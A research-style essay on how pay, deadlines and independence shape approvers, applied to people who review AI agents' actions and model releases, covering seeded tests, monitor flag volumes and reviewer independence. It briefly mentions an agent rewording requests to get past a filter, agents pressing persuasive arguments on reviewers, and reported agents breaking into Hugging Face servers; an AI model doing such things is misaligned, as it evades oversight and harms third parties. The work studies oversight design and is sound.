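The judges may also have followed the algorithm because it gave them something else to blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated this motive from the information that an algorithm provides. Bail judges in Kentucky already received an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, but the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, after adjusting for judges who had previously ignored the predictions.

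The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes less damaging to the judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the official advice. Albright called this "reputational cover" in an earlier version of the paper. The data fit this explanation, but they can't show what the judges were thinking, and some may simply have deferred to the policy.

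An AI that calls a request safe could provide the same cover. If its assurance halved the blame for an unsafe approval, the reviewer in the middle row of the table would block only when harm seemed more than 40% likely, up from 25%. This could happen even if the reviewer didn't believe the agent's argument, as long as a manager would later find it a reasonable excuse.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists risk more by contradicting an AI than they gain by sharing its mistake. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), from Brown University, describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if an AI had found it. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave radiologists little protection, according to Code & Cure, a medical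 podcast.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors were less severe when they heard how often the AI made errors. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later study in which 53% of mock jurors found the radiologist liable when he or she had read the scan twice, a smaller share than after a single reading. These mock jurors were responding to hypothetical cases, while real juries hear lawyers and experts from both sides.

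Radiologists seem to read X-rays differently when they expect an AI's results to stay on file. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first alone and then with AI results that were wrong for 12 of the patients. The wrong results led them to miss more findings and raise more false alarms. They made fewer of these errors when they believed the AI's results would be deleted rather than kept.

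The group was tiny, but the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to make oversight accountable by keeping thorough records. A log that stores the agent's recommendation next to the reviewer's decision lets an auditor see who was right. But if a reviewer overrules the agent and turns out to be wrong, the log is also written proof that the reviewer ignored good advice.

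## Pay and penalties for people who approve for a living

For umpires, judges and radiologists, the main penalty for a mistake is damage to their reputation. Employers can also tie pay to each decision, as banks do with loan officers, and governments can change the pay or deadlines of the people who approve factories, medicines and patents. These people can make the same two mistakes as a human overseeing an AI. In lending, approving a loan that ends in default is an unsafe approval, and rejecting someone who would have repaid is a wrongful block.

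### Paying loan officers for volume or for repayment

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, ran an experiment with about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers judged real small-business loan applications that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session had six files: four good loans, one default and one application the bank had rejected. The officers didn't know this mix.

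The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each session. The amounts below are in rupees per decision, and a typical participant earned about 125 rupees an hour at work. The last column applies the threshold model to each scheme.

| Scheme | Approve, borrower repays | Approve, borrower defaults | Decline | Approving pays best if default seems less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
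| Strong incentives | 50 | −100 | 0 | 33% |
| Volume pay | 20 | 20 | 0 | Always pays best |

Compared with the baseline, strong incentives made approving a bad loan ten times as costly to the officer and refusing a good loan five times as costly. The effort model therefore predicts more checking, and the threshold model predicts more refusals of both good and bad loans.

Cole and colleagues found that strong incentives mostly made the officers check more. They opened 0.4 more sections of each file, from an average of about five. In sessions where extra sections cost 3 rupees each, they opened 0.8 to 1.2 more, from an average of about four. They approved 11 percentage points fewer of the loans that later defaulted, while their overall approval rate fell by somewhere between almost nothing and 3.6 points. Only one file in six was a default, so the drop in bad approvals alone would lower the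 overall rate by 1.8 points. The approval rate for the other files can therefore have fallen by at most about two points.

This is some of the best evidence that a larger stake can make experienced reviewers more discerning. The task was still hard for them. Across all the schemes, they made the right decision 64% of the time, slightly less than the 67% they would have achieved by approving every file.

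Volume pay raised approvals by about eight percentage points, for good and bad loans alike. Officers didn't read significantly less than on baseline pay, so volume pay probably lowered their threshold for approval more than their effort, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real drop in reading. Officers still refused about a fifth of the files, whereas a purely selfish officer would have approved them all unread. Cole and colleagues think career concerns explain this. Older officers, who have less career ahead of them, read less of each file, and officers from private banks, where promotion is probably faster, read more.

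### Late bonuses and real losses

In some sessions the officers had to wait 90 days for their money. Officers who had to pay for information bought 1.2 more sections per file under strong incentives with immediate payment than under the baseline. When the same payment was delayed, they bought about half a section fewer than under the baseline. The delay also seemed to make loans less profitable, though under strong incentives that difference could be due to chance. Impatience, a shortage of cash, or doubt that they would still be there to collect the money could explain the result.

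Delay was also useful, because it weakens a reward whether that reward encourages careful or careless approval. Loans that officers approved for a delayed volume bonus were more profitable than those they approved for an immediate one.

Cole and colleagues also tested whether officers behave differently when a penalty can take money they already have. Normally, bad approvals could wipe out an officer's earnings for the session but no more. In 163 sessions, officers started with an extra 200 rupees, enough to cover the worst possible losses, and kept whatever remained. They read slightly more and approved slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Losing 200 rupees is much less serious than losing a job, so the result is weak evidence about severe penalties.

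Differences between officers were larger than the effect of pay. Under baseline pay, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort read 45% more sections than one at the 25th. Strong incentives raised reading by 23% over baseline pay. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing conscientious reviewers than by raising everyone's bonus.

### Loans that looked safe on paper

The Indian officers also rated the risk of each loan. Their pay didn't depend on these ratings, and the researchers told them that the staff running the sessions never looked at the ratings. Officers still rated the same loans about 0.16 standard deviations safer when they were on volume pay. They may have looked less hard for warning signs, wanted their paperwork to match their approvals, or talked themselves into believing that the loans were good.

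Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied what happened when a bank in the United States rewarded loan officers for the volume of loans they made. The number of new loans rose by 31%, their average size by 15% and the default rate by 24%. Some of the extra lending came from officers finding new customers, as the bank intended, and not from weaker checks. But an earlier version of the study, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, traced the bad loans to lax approval and aggressive terms, and found that the bad loans were more common at the end of the month.

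The approved loans looked no riskier than before in the bank's records, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power. A manager who audited the files would have found nothing wrong. The same could happen with a risk report if its writers earned a bonus for launching on time. Their ratings might drift towards "safe" without anyone falsifying a test result, and a release reviewer who relied on those ratings would underestimate the risk.

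Taking the decision away from the officer doesn't fully solve this. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, studied a lender that paid officers for volume but used an automated score to decide each application. Officers increasingly re-entered applications until the score passed the cut-off, and loans that took extra tries were more likely to default. A coding agent that rewords a request after an automated filter blocks it could exploit the same weakness, even if it never deceives a person.

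### Auditors who work for the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors had a lot to lose in principle, because the regulator could decertify anyone who filed an inaccurate report. But almost nobody checked the reports, and a reputation for leniency brought auditors more business.

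Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The full set of measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the engineers' readings for particulates (fine airborne dust) were over the legal limit, but the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

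Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits back-checks.
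- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

By the end of the second year, false reports of compliance had fallen by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new system still reported compliance about five points more often than the engineers did, so there is little sign that they protected themselves by failing clean factories. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors told the truth, made nearly all of the cuts.

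Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme. An AI company that chooses and pays its own outside reviewers resembles the factories in the old system in that respect, even if it forbids the reviewers to own its shares.

### Which part of the package worked

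The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though timing and side comparisons offer some clues.

Auditors in the new system reported more pollution than other auditors from the beginning, before any bonus existed. When the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, their reported readings jumped by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. Duflo and colleagues conclude that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own. That is plausible, but the researchers had also shown each auditor how the formula scored the first year's readings, so some of the jump might have come from that feedback, or from seeing that somebody really was comparing the numbers.

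The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, engineers also made unannounced visits to factories in the ordinary system, where auditors didn't expect them. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at these factories, but not at factories in the new system, where they already knew that checks were likely. This fits the idea that the chance of a check makes people more honest even when their pay stays the same. Duflo and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative, because nobody randomised which firms had a recent check.

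Generous pay alone can't explain much. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but travelling to a factory, taking samples and analysing them cost an estimated 26,000 more than inventing the results. On average, an auditor who switched from inventing readings to measuring them would have made slightly less profit per audit. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but without back-checks an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

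The data don't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning about motives. If factories could choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone else paid the fee. If factories had to accept an assigned auditor but could negotiate the price, they could pay too little for a proper audit.

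### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Government examiners rarely earn a bonus per approval, but their agencies can have money at stake. In 1992, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The agency had to review 90% of priority drug applications within six months and 90% of the rest within 12 months, later shortened to ten. If it fell behind, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

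*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that once the deadlines were in place, approvals clustered just before them. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, unusually few approvals came in the sixth month.

It is much less certain whether the rush let through more dangerous drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA immediately disputed the data. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA's records of approval times differed from Carpenter's, and its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, denied that the agency would approve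 a drug before it was ready.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter then admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, the severe safety warnings printed on a drug's label, and said the FDA had missed many too. His corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. These percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably.

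The 2012 paper used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this dataset also contained clear errors. After correcting them and adjusting for other possible explanations, they found the link between deadlines and safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, and Carpenter had a published finding to defend.

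Even a solid link might not mean that haste caused the harm, because difficult drugs take longer to review and may be riskier anyway. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators approve more drugs at month-ends, before holidays and in December, and that these drugs have more adverse effects. December accounts for about 20% of all approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. A drug's risks have little obvious connection with the time of year, so haste is a more natural explanation here, though companies may time their applications in ways that matter.

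If deadlines do lead to more unsafe approvals, one reason may be that the FDA faces a faster and more certain penalty for missing a deadline than for approving an unsafe drug. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline, and that the budget cut follows quickly. A bad approval damages the agency's reputation slowly, uncertainly or not at all. The studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they can't show how many good drugs it wrongly refused, or how many patients benefited from earlier treatment.

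### Patent examiners with less time

Studying patent examiners helps separate the effect of time from that of other incentives. At the US patent office, a promotion reduces the time an examiner may spend on each application. In a 2017 study, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

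Promoted examiners have more experience and higher salaries than before, so we might expect them to make better decisions. A lack of skill or pay is therefore an unlikely explanation for the extra grants. But promotion also brings more freedom from supervisors, so having less time per application may not be the only cause. In AI oversight, a senior reviewer with 200 prompts a day may likewise check each one less thoroughly than a junior colleague with 20.

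### Whether the size of the stake matters

These studies suggest that the amount of money at stake may matter less than what approvers are paid for, who chooses them, how much time they have and whether anyone checks their work. The table shows which mistakes changed in each case.

| Study | What changed | Unsafe approvals | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues, strong incentives | Larger stake, with the heaviest penalty for defaults | Fell by 11 points | Little change |
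| Cole and colleagues, volume pay | Payment for every approval | Rose | Fell |
| Agarwal and Ben-David | Volume pay instead of a fixed salary | Default rate rose by 24% | Unknown |
| Duflo and colleagues | Independence, back-checks and later a bonus | Fell by about 80% | Little sign of a rise |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Deadlines with fees at risk | Rose, but the FDA disputes it | Unknown |
| Frakes and Wasserman | Less time per application | Rose | Unknown |

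The loan studies clearly support the view that it matters which decisions the pay rewards. Volume pay offered at most 20 rupees per file, much less than strong incentives did, yet it changed the overall approval rate by more. But the same experiment is also the strongest evidence that size matters, because the baseline scheme already rewarded good judgment and raising the stakes made officers better at rejecting bad loans. A larger stake seems to help if it rewards the right decision, arrives soon and applies to people who can learn something by reading further.

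The Gujarat study shows that a personal stake achieves little when the client controls the auditor's income and no one verifies the work. Under that system, the threat of decertification had failed to keep auditors honest for years, although nobody tried a much larger fine. Money may still matter once auditors are independent and their work is checked, since the accuracy bonus was itself a personal stake.

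The patent study is the clearest evidence on the effect of limited time. The FDA case is consistent with it, but the FDA's deadlines came with a financial reward for speed, so the effect of too little time can't be separated from that of a badly aimed incentive. None of these studies varied the size of the stake and the approver's independence separately, as a fair comparison of those two factors would require.

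### How AI approvals differ

None of these approvers had to resist an applicant who could argue back within seconds. The Indian loan officers never met the borrowers, and the files didn't change during review. Factories pressured their auditors by controlling the fee, and drug companies work on their cases for years. An AI agent can send dozens of requests in an afternoon and adapt each one to the reviewer's last objection. The field studies are therefore much better evidence about the effects of pay than about how well approvers resist persuasion.

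Banks also know roughly how many loans fail, and failures are common enough for a bonus to depend on catching them. Under strong incentives in the Indian experiment, an officer who approved all six files would have earned nothing, because the four good loans brought in 200 rupees and the two bad ones cost 200. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, the same scheme would pay 49.85 rupees per request for approving everything and 49.95 for perfect judgment. The difference of a tenth of a rupee would be too little to make reading the files worthwhile. Unsafe requests may be similarly rare for reviewers of AI actions, who may not know the rate.

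Bad loans also come to light quickly. In the data Cole and colleagues used, more than 90% of defaults happened within five months, but paying the bonus three months late was still enough to cancel its effect. Problems with a drug can take years to appear, but doctors and regulators keep watching for them, whereas many unsafe approvals of AI actions are never discovered.

Back-checks avoid the wait, because an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions within days. A second team could also rerun a test of a model's dangerous abilities, which would expose a reviewer who had skipped the work or distorted the results. But the auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, and their main failing was dishonesty. If a test misses a dangerous ability the model has, two honest teams can run it correctly and both approve the release.

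## Designing incentives for people who approve AI actions and deployments

An employer can check whether reviewers read what they approve by mixing seeded test cases in with the real requests and paying reviewers for each one they catch. A seeded test case is a request that the employer knows is unsafe but that does nothing if approved. Employers learn much faster this way than by waiting for real disasters. The back-checks in Gujarat gave auditors much the same reason to do their work properly.

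### A bonus for each catch

Suppose that a check costs a reviewer 50 cents' worth of time and raises the chance of catching an unsafe request from 10%, at a glance, to 70%. Checking pays if

(share of requests that can earn the bonus) × 0.6 × bonus > $0.50.

The bonus has to exceed about $833 if 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe and reviewers earn it only for catching real unsafe requests, but about $42 is enough if 2 in every 100 requests are tests and catching one also earns it.

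The smaller bonus doesn't save the employer money, because both schemes have to cover the cost of checking. With the smaller bonus, a reviewer who checks everything over 1,000 requests catches 14 of the 20 tests and earns $588. With the larger bonus and no tests, the same reviewer would catch 0.7 unsafe requests on average and earn $583.

Tests have the advantage of being frequent, and the employer controls their rate. A reviewer who handles 200 requests a day would see four tests a day but only one real unsafe request a week. The employer can also announce how common the tests are, whereas nobody knows the true share of unsafe requests. If that share were 1 in 10,000, the bonus for a real catch would need to be over $8,000, while the bonus for catching a test would stay at $42.

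Those 1,000 requests contain about one real unsafe request, and careful checking raises the chance of stopping it by 60 percentage points. The employer therefore pays roughly $1,000 for each additional unsafe request stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage such a request would do.

A reviewer could also collect every bonus by blocking everything. Per 100 requests, that would earn $84 for the two tests, so the charge for each of the 98 wrongful blocks must be at least 86 cents to make this unprofitable. But careful reviewers will sometimes block safe requests too. With a $42 bonus, checking leaves them less than half a cent per request better off than glancing, and if they wrongly block 2% of safe requests, the charges of 1.7 cents per request exceed that gain. The bonus therefore has to be higher. With a bonus of $50 and a charge of $1.05, checking beats glancing by about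 8 cents per request, and blocking everything loses money.

Someone also has to decide which blocks were wrong, and checking every block would be expensive. The employer could plant safe requests that look alarming and charge overseers only for blocking those. With two of these in every 100 requests, the charge would have to equal the $42 bonus.

This kind of scheme suits employees whose job is to review requests. Most people who approve a coding agent's commands are its users, and a software company can't fine its customers for approving commands too quickly. The company could still show them seeded tests and tell them which ones they missed.

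### When reviewers can tell which requests are tests

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes seeded tests for the people who review agents' work inside AI companies. It points out that US regulators already require something similar in airport screening and in clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't. Apollo has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle what those monitors flag.

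Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Paying reviewers $42 for each test makes this worse, since it gives them a reason to learn what tests look like. If reviewers recognised an invented customer name used in half of the tests, they could collect the bonuses for that half without reading anything else. The bonus needed to make them check the remaining requests would then roughly double, to about $83.

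Reviewers can also recognize a test by what happens after they approve it. If a real command produces output within a second and a test command produces nothing, reviewers will soon notice and tell each other. The employer would have to simulate a plausible result and wait until the reviewer had moved on before revealing that it was a test.

Bonuses for catching real problems have a different weakness, because a developer directing an agent could provoke it into proposing a dangerous command and then collect the bonus for blocking it. Paying for effort instead encourages people to complete the required steps without thinking carefully, as the flat bonus in *When Thinking Pays Off* did.

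Mitchell and colleagues recommend responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer can later use for other purposes, and that measures tend to become less informative once people are rewarded for them (Goodhart's law). One partial remedy for the latter is to add a second set of tests, with a different design, that reviewers are not paid for catching. If reviewers catch more of the paid tests but not more of the unpaid ones, they have learned to spot the paid tests.

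Tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses as well as inventing failures. Experts would first establish the right answer to each past case without time pressure, and the employer would then see what reviewers catch under a normal workload. This makes the tests more realistic, but they still cover only types of failure that someone has already noticed.

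To find kinds of unsafe requests that it hasn't planted as tests, an employer can review a random sample of unflagged requests again, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. These reviews find too few misses to be a good basis for pay. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe and reviewers catch 70% of the unsafe ones, a second team would have to reread about 3,300 approvals to find one miss. But a single miss of an unfamiliar kind might be worth that effort, because the employer could then plant similar requests.

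Override rates cost less to measure than catch rates on seeded tests, but they are easier to misread. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), someone who never overrules a machine that is known to make errors isn't reviewing it, but this holds only over a long enough period. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, a perfect reviewer who handles 200 requests a day would have nothing to block on about 82% of days. Seeded tests give an answer sooner. After a month with 80 of them, the employer would know a reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

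### Other ways to improve the same decision

Better tools can reduce the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile. In the example above, a tool that halved the time a check takes would cut the necessary bonus from $42 to $21. If the tool also made the danger plain enough that a check caught every unsafe request, the bonus would fall to about $14.

The table sets a larger stake beside five alternatives. The evidence comes from tasks too different for an exact ranking.

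| Change | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Larger stake | Loan officers approved 11 points fewer bad loans, but a hundredfold bonus did little for most of the Nairobi puzzles | No help to someone who trusts the AI more than themselves |
| Fewer requests | Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts | A person never sees what the filter wrongly allows |
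| Cheaper verification | Highlighting the AI's route through a maze had over twice the estimated effect of a fiftyfold rise in pay | The agent may control what the display shows |
| Independent evidence | Students accountable for accuracy made fewer errors when they could check an aid against reliable instruments | The other source may have the same blind spots |
| Judgment recorded first | Analysts in Anthropic's trial often had no position when the agent stated its own | 60% of those who had a position switched when the agent disagreed |
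| Second reviewer | Planting known cases did not improve on two readings of each mammogram | Each reviewer may leave the checking to the other |

Sending the reviewer fewer requests works much like planting tests. Suppose a filter forwards 50 of every 1,000 requests to a person, and those 50 include the one unsafe request 90% of the time. The share of unsafe requests in the reviewer's queue rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, and the bonus needed for a real catch falls from $833 to about $46. The reviewer also spends $25 worth of time on checks instead of $500. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automating decisions about low-risk, reversible actions for this reason, while leaving some decisions to people so that they stay in practice.

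A filter can pass so few cases to reviewers that their incentives hardly matter. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. Higher pay would not help those reviewers catch problems in records they never see. Spending on more reviewers or better automatic sorting would probably achieve more than larger bonuses for the existing reviewers.

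Alertness also doesn't help if the reviewer can't act in time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests putting human checkpoints only where intervention can still change the outcome, and warns that if an agent keeps working while a request is pending, the answer may no longer matter.

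Independent evidence matters most when the agent is persuasive. An employer can run a command on a copy of the files and show the reviewer what changed, so that the decision doesn't rest on the agent's explanation. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. A larger stake makes reviewers study whatever they are shown more closely, so showing them independent evidence should also make the stake more useful. However, a script may behave differently on a copy, and a second AI that writes the comparison may miss the same things as the first.

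Recording a judgment before reading the AI's case would be tedious for single commands, but it is practical for releases. Before opening the developer's safety case, a reviewer could write down which test results would justify approval and which would rule it out. The reviewer would then judge the developer's argument against a standard it hadn't influenced. However, a reviewer who wrote "block" first may dismiss a good answer.

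Adding a second reviewer can weaken the first reviewer's incentive to check carefully. If an employer penalises both reviewers only when an unsafe request gets past both, and each expects the other to catch 70% of unsafe requests, the value of each reviewer's check falls by 70%. The penalty would have to be more than three times as large to justify the same check. The employer can avoid this by hiding each reviewer's decision from the other until both have answered, and by scoring them separately.

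Reviewers' mistakes also have to differ. If two reviewers each catch 70% of unsafe requests and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, because both find the same cases hard, 24% get past both. In Anthropic's trial, the testers caught very few of the commands that the automated classifier missed.

### Release decisions with late or missing outcomes

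Pistillo and colleagues would extend seeded tests to the people who make the final decision on a release. Some of the AI agents' proposals would contain deliberate flaws, and the company would report how many of these the deciders rejected. This could reveal an approval process that has become a formality. But there are too few decisions to base individual bonuses on the results. If a reviewer caught three of four planted flaws in a year, their true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 19% to 99%. Planting a flaw in a live safety report could also mislead people who read it before the correction. It would be safer to plant flaws in the files of past releases and use those for practice.

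The company could get more outcomes to score by asking reviewers for predictions before each release. They might estimate the chance that outside testers will get past a particular safeguard within a month, or that users will report a certain kind of failure. With four releases a year, ten predictions per release would give 40 results. Reviewers could learn from these frequent results, as the forecasters in the ten-month tournament did. However, problems that appear within a month may have little to do with a rare catastrophe.

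When the risk is a catastrophe, the company can only review how the reviewers reached their decision. An auditor could ask whether they opened the raw results, what the strongest case against release was, and who answered it. Reviewers should know about the audit before they read the file. The auditor has to understand the tests well enough to find a gap that the reviewers missed.

Deferred pay is the usual proposal when outcomes take years to appear. A company might hold back $200,000 of a reviewer's pay for three years and cancel it if an approval turned out to be negligent. But for the Indian loan officers, delay weakened both the incentive to approve everything and the incentive to judge well. This suggests deferring any reward for launching, but not relying on a distant penalty to make people careful.

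Under the threshold model, deferred pay also seems to be an expensive way to change a decision. Suppose blocking a safe model would cost the reviewer the equivalent of $10,000 in goodwill and promotion prospects, and they think a disaster would have an even chance of costing them the $200,000. An unsafe approval would then cost them $100,000 on average, so they should block if harm seems more than 9% likely. To lower that threshold to 1%, the company would have to hold back nearly $2 million. Reducing the reviewer's cost of blocking a safe model from $10,000 to $1,000 would have almost the same effect.

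### Taking the cost out of saying no

One way to reduce that cost is to separate reviewers from release targets. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody who benefits from an AI's output should approve it, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. For a release reviewer, this would mean getting no launch bonus and not reporting to a manager responsible for the launch date. However, a reviewer from outside the product team will usually know the model less well than the people who helped to build it.

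Splitting one large decision into several may also help. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and another before release. A reviewer can then refuse a public release without shelving the model, which should make refusal easier. Reviewers at the earlier stage still face pressure from colleagues who want to use the model in their work. Internal use can also be dangerous, and each approval may make the next one look like a formality.

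Automatic stops spare overseers from having to explain to colleagues why they interrupted an expensive run. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an OpenAI rule that stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic rule can only cover events that someone defined in advance, and the company can still change it.

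Competition can weaken safety rules even when reviewers are well protected. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not rise. A reviewer might then have to argue about a rival's actions as well as the model under review.

Outside reviewers don't need a promotion from the company, but they may want its next contract. OpenAI has started a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cool-off periods and dispute resolution. A cool-off period makes it harder for assessors to use their work to get a job at the company. Apollo has an interest in the independent examination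 of AI companies that its own report recommends, although that doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

Independence and a strong personal reason to be accurate also do little if assessors can't see the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues say that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, which METR carried out at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

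### Which way shares and careers push

Many senior staff at AI companies own shares, so a release changes their wealth directly. For example, an executive might own $10 million of shares that would gain 5%, or $500,000, after a successful launch and lose half their value after a disaster. If the executive cared only about this money, they would approve the release unless a disaster seemed more than 9% likely. If they could sell half of their shares before any harm came to light, this threshold would rise to about 17%.

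Most people outside the company would presumably want a far lower limit. A disaster lowers the share price only by what it costs the company, which may be a small part of what it costs everyone else, and shareholders can't lose more than they own. A rule against selling for several years would bring the executive's limit back to 9%, but no lower. Shares are still better than a launch bonus, which gives the holder nothing to lose.

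Career prospects can make approvers more or less cautious, depending on who decides them. A manager who wants to run the next product team may prefer a reputation for getting models released. A safety specialist whose next employer might be a government institute or an outside evaluator gains from a reputation for rigour. Ambition can also make people work harder, as it seemed to among the younger loan officers.

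Release reviewers also watch what happens to other people who raise concerns. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

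The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

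OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the company's account is right, the case concerns confidentiality, which outside assessment also depends on. But a reviewer considering an objection to a release knows no more than other outsiders, and may reasonably conclude that objecting is now riskier. The comparison is less direct because the three were researchers, not the people who sign off releases. Written rules on what staff may tell an outside assessor would help whichever account is right, because reviewers would know in advance whether a conversation was allowed. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded assessments, published five weeks later, include a section on discussions with employees.

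### What the law puts at stake, and for whom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to overreliance, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most permission prompts from coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

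The Act places these duties on the companies that make and use the systems. Those companies can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the employee who clicks "approve" cannot be fined under the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

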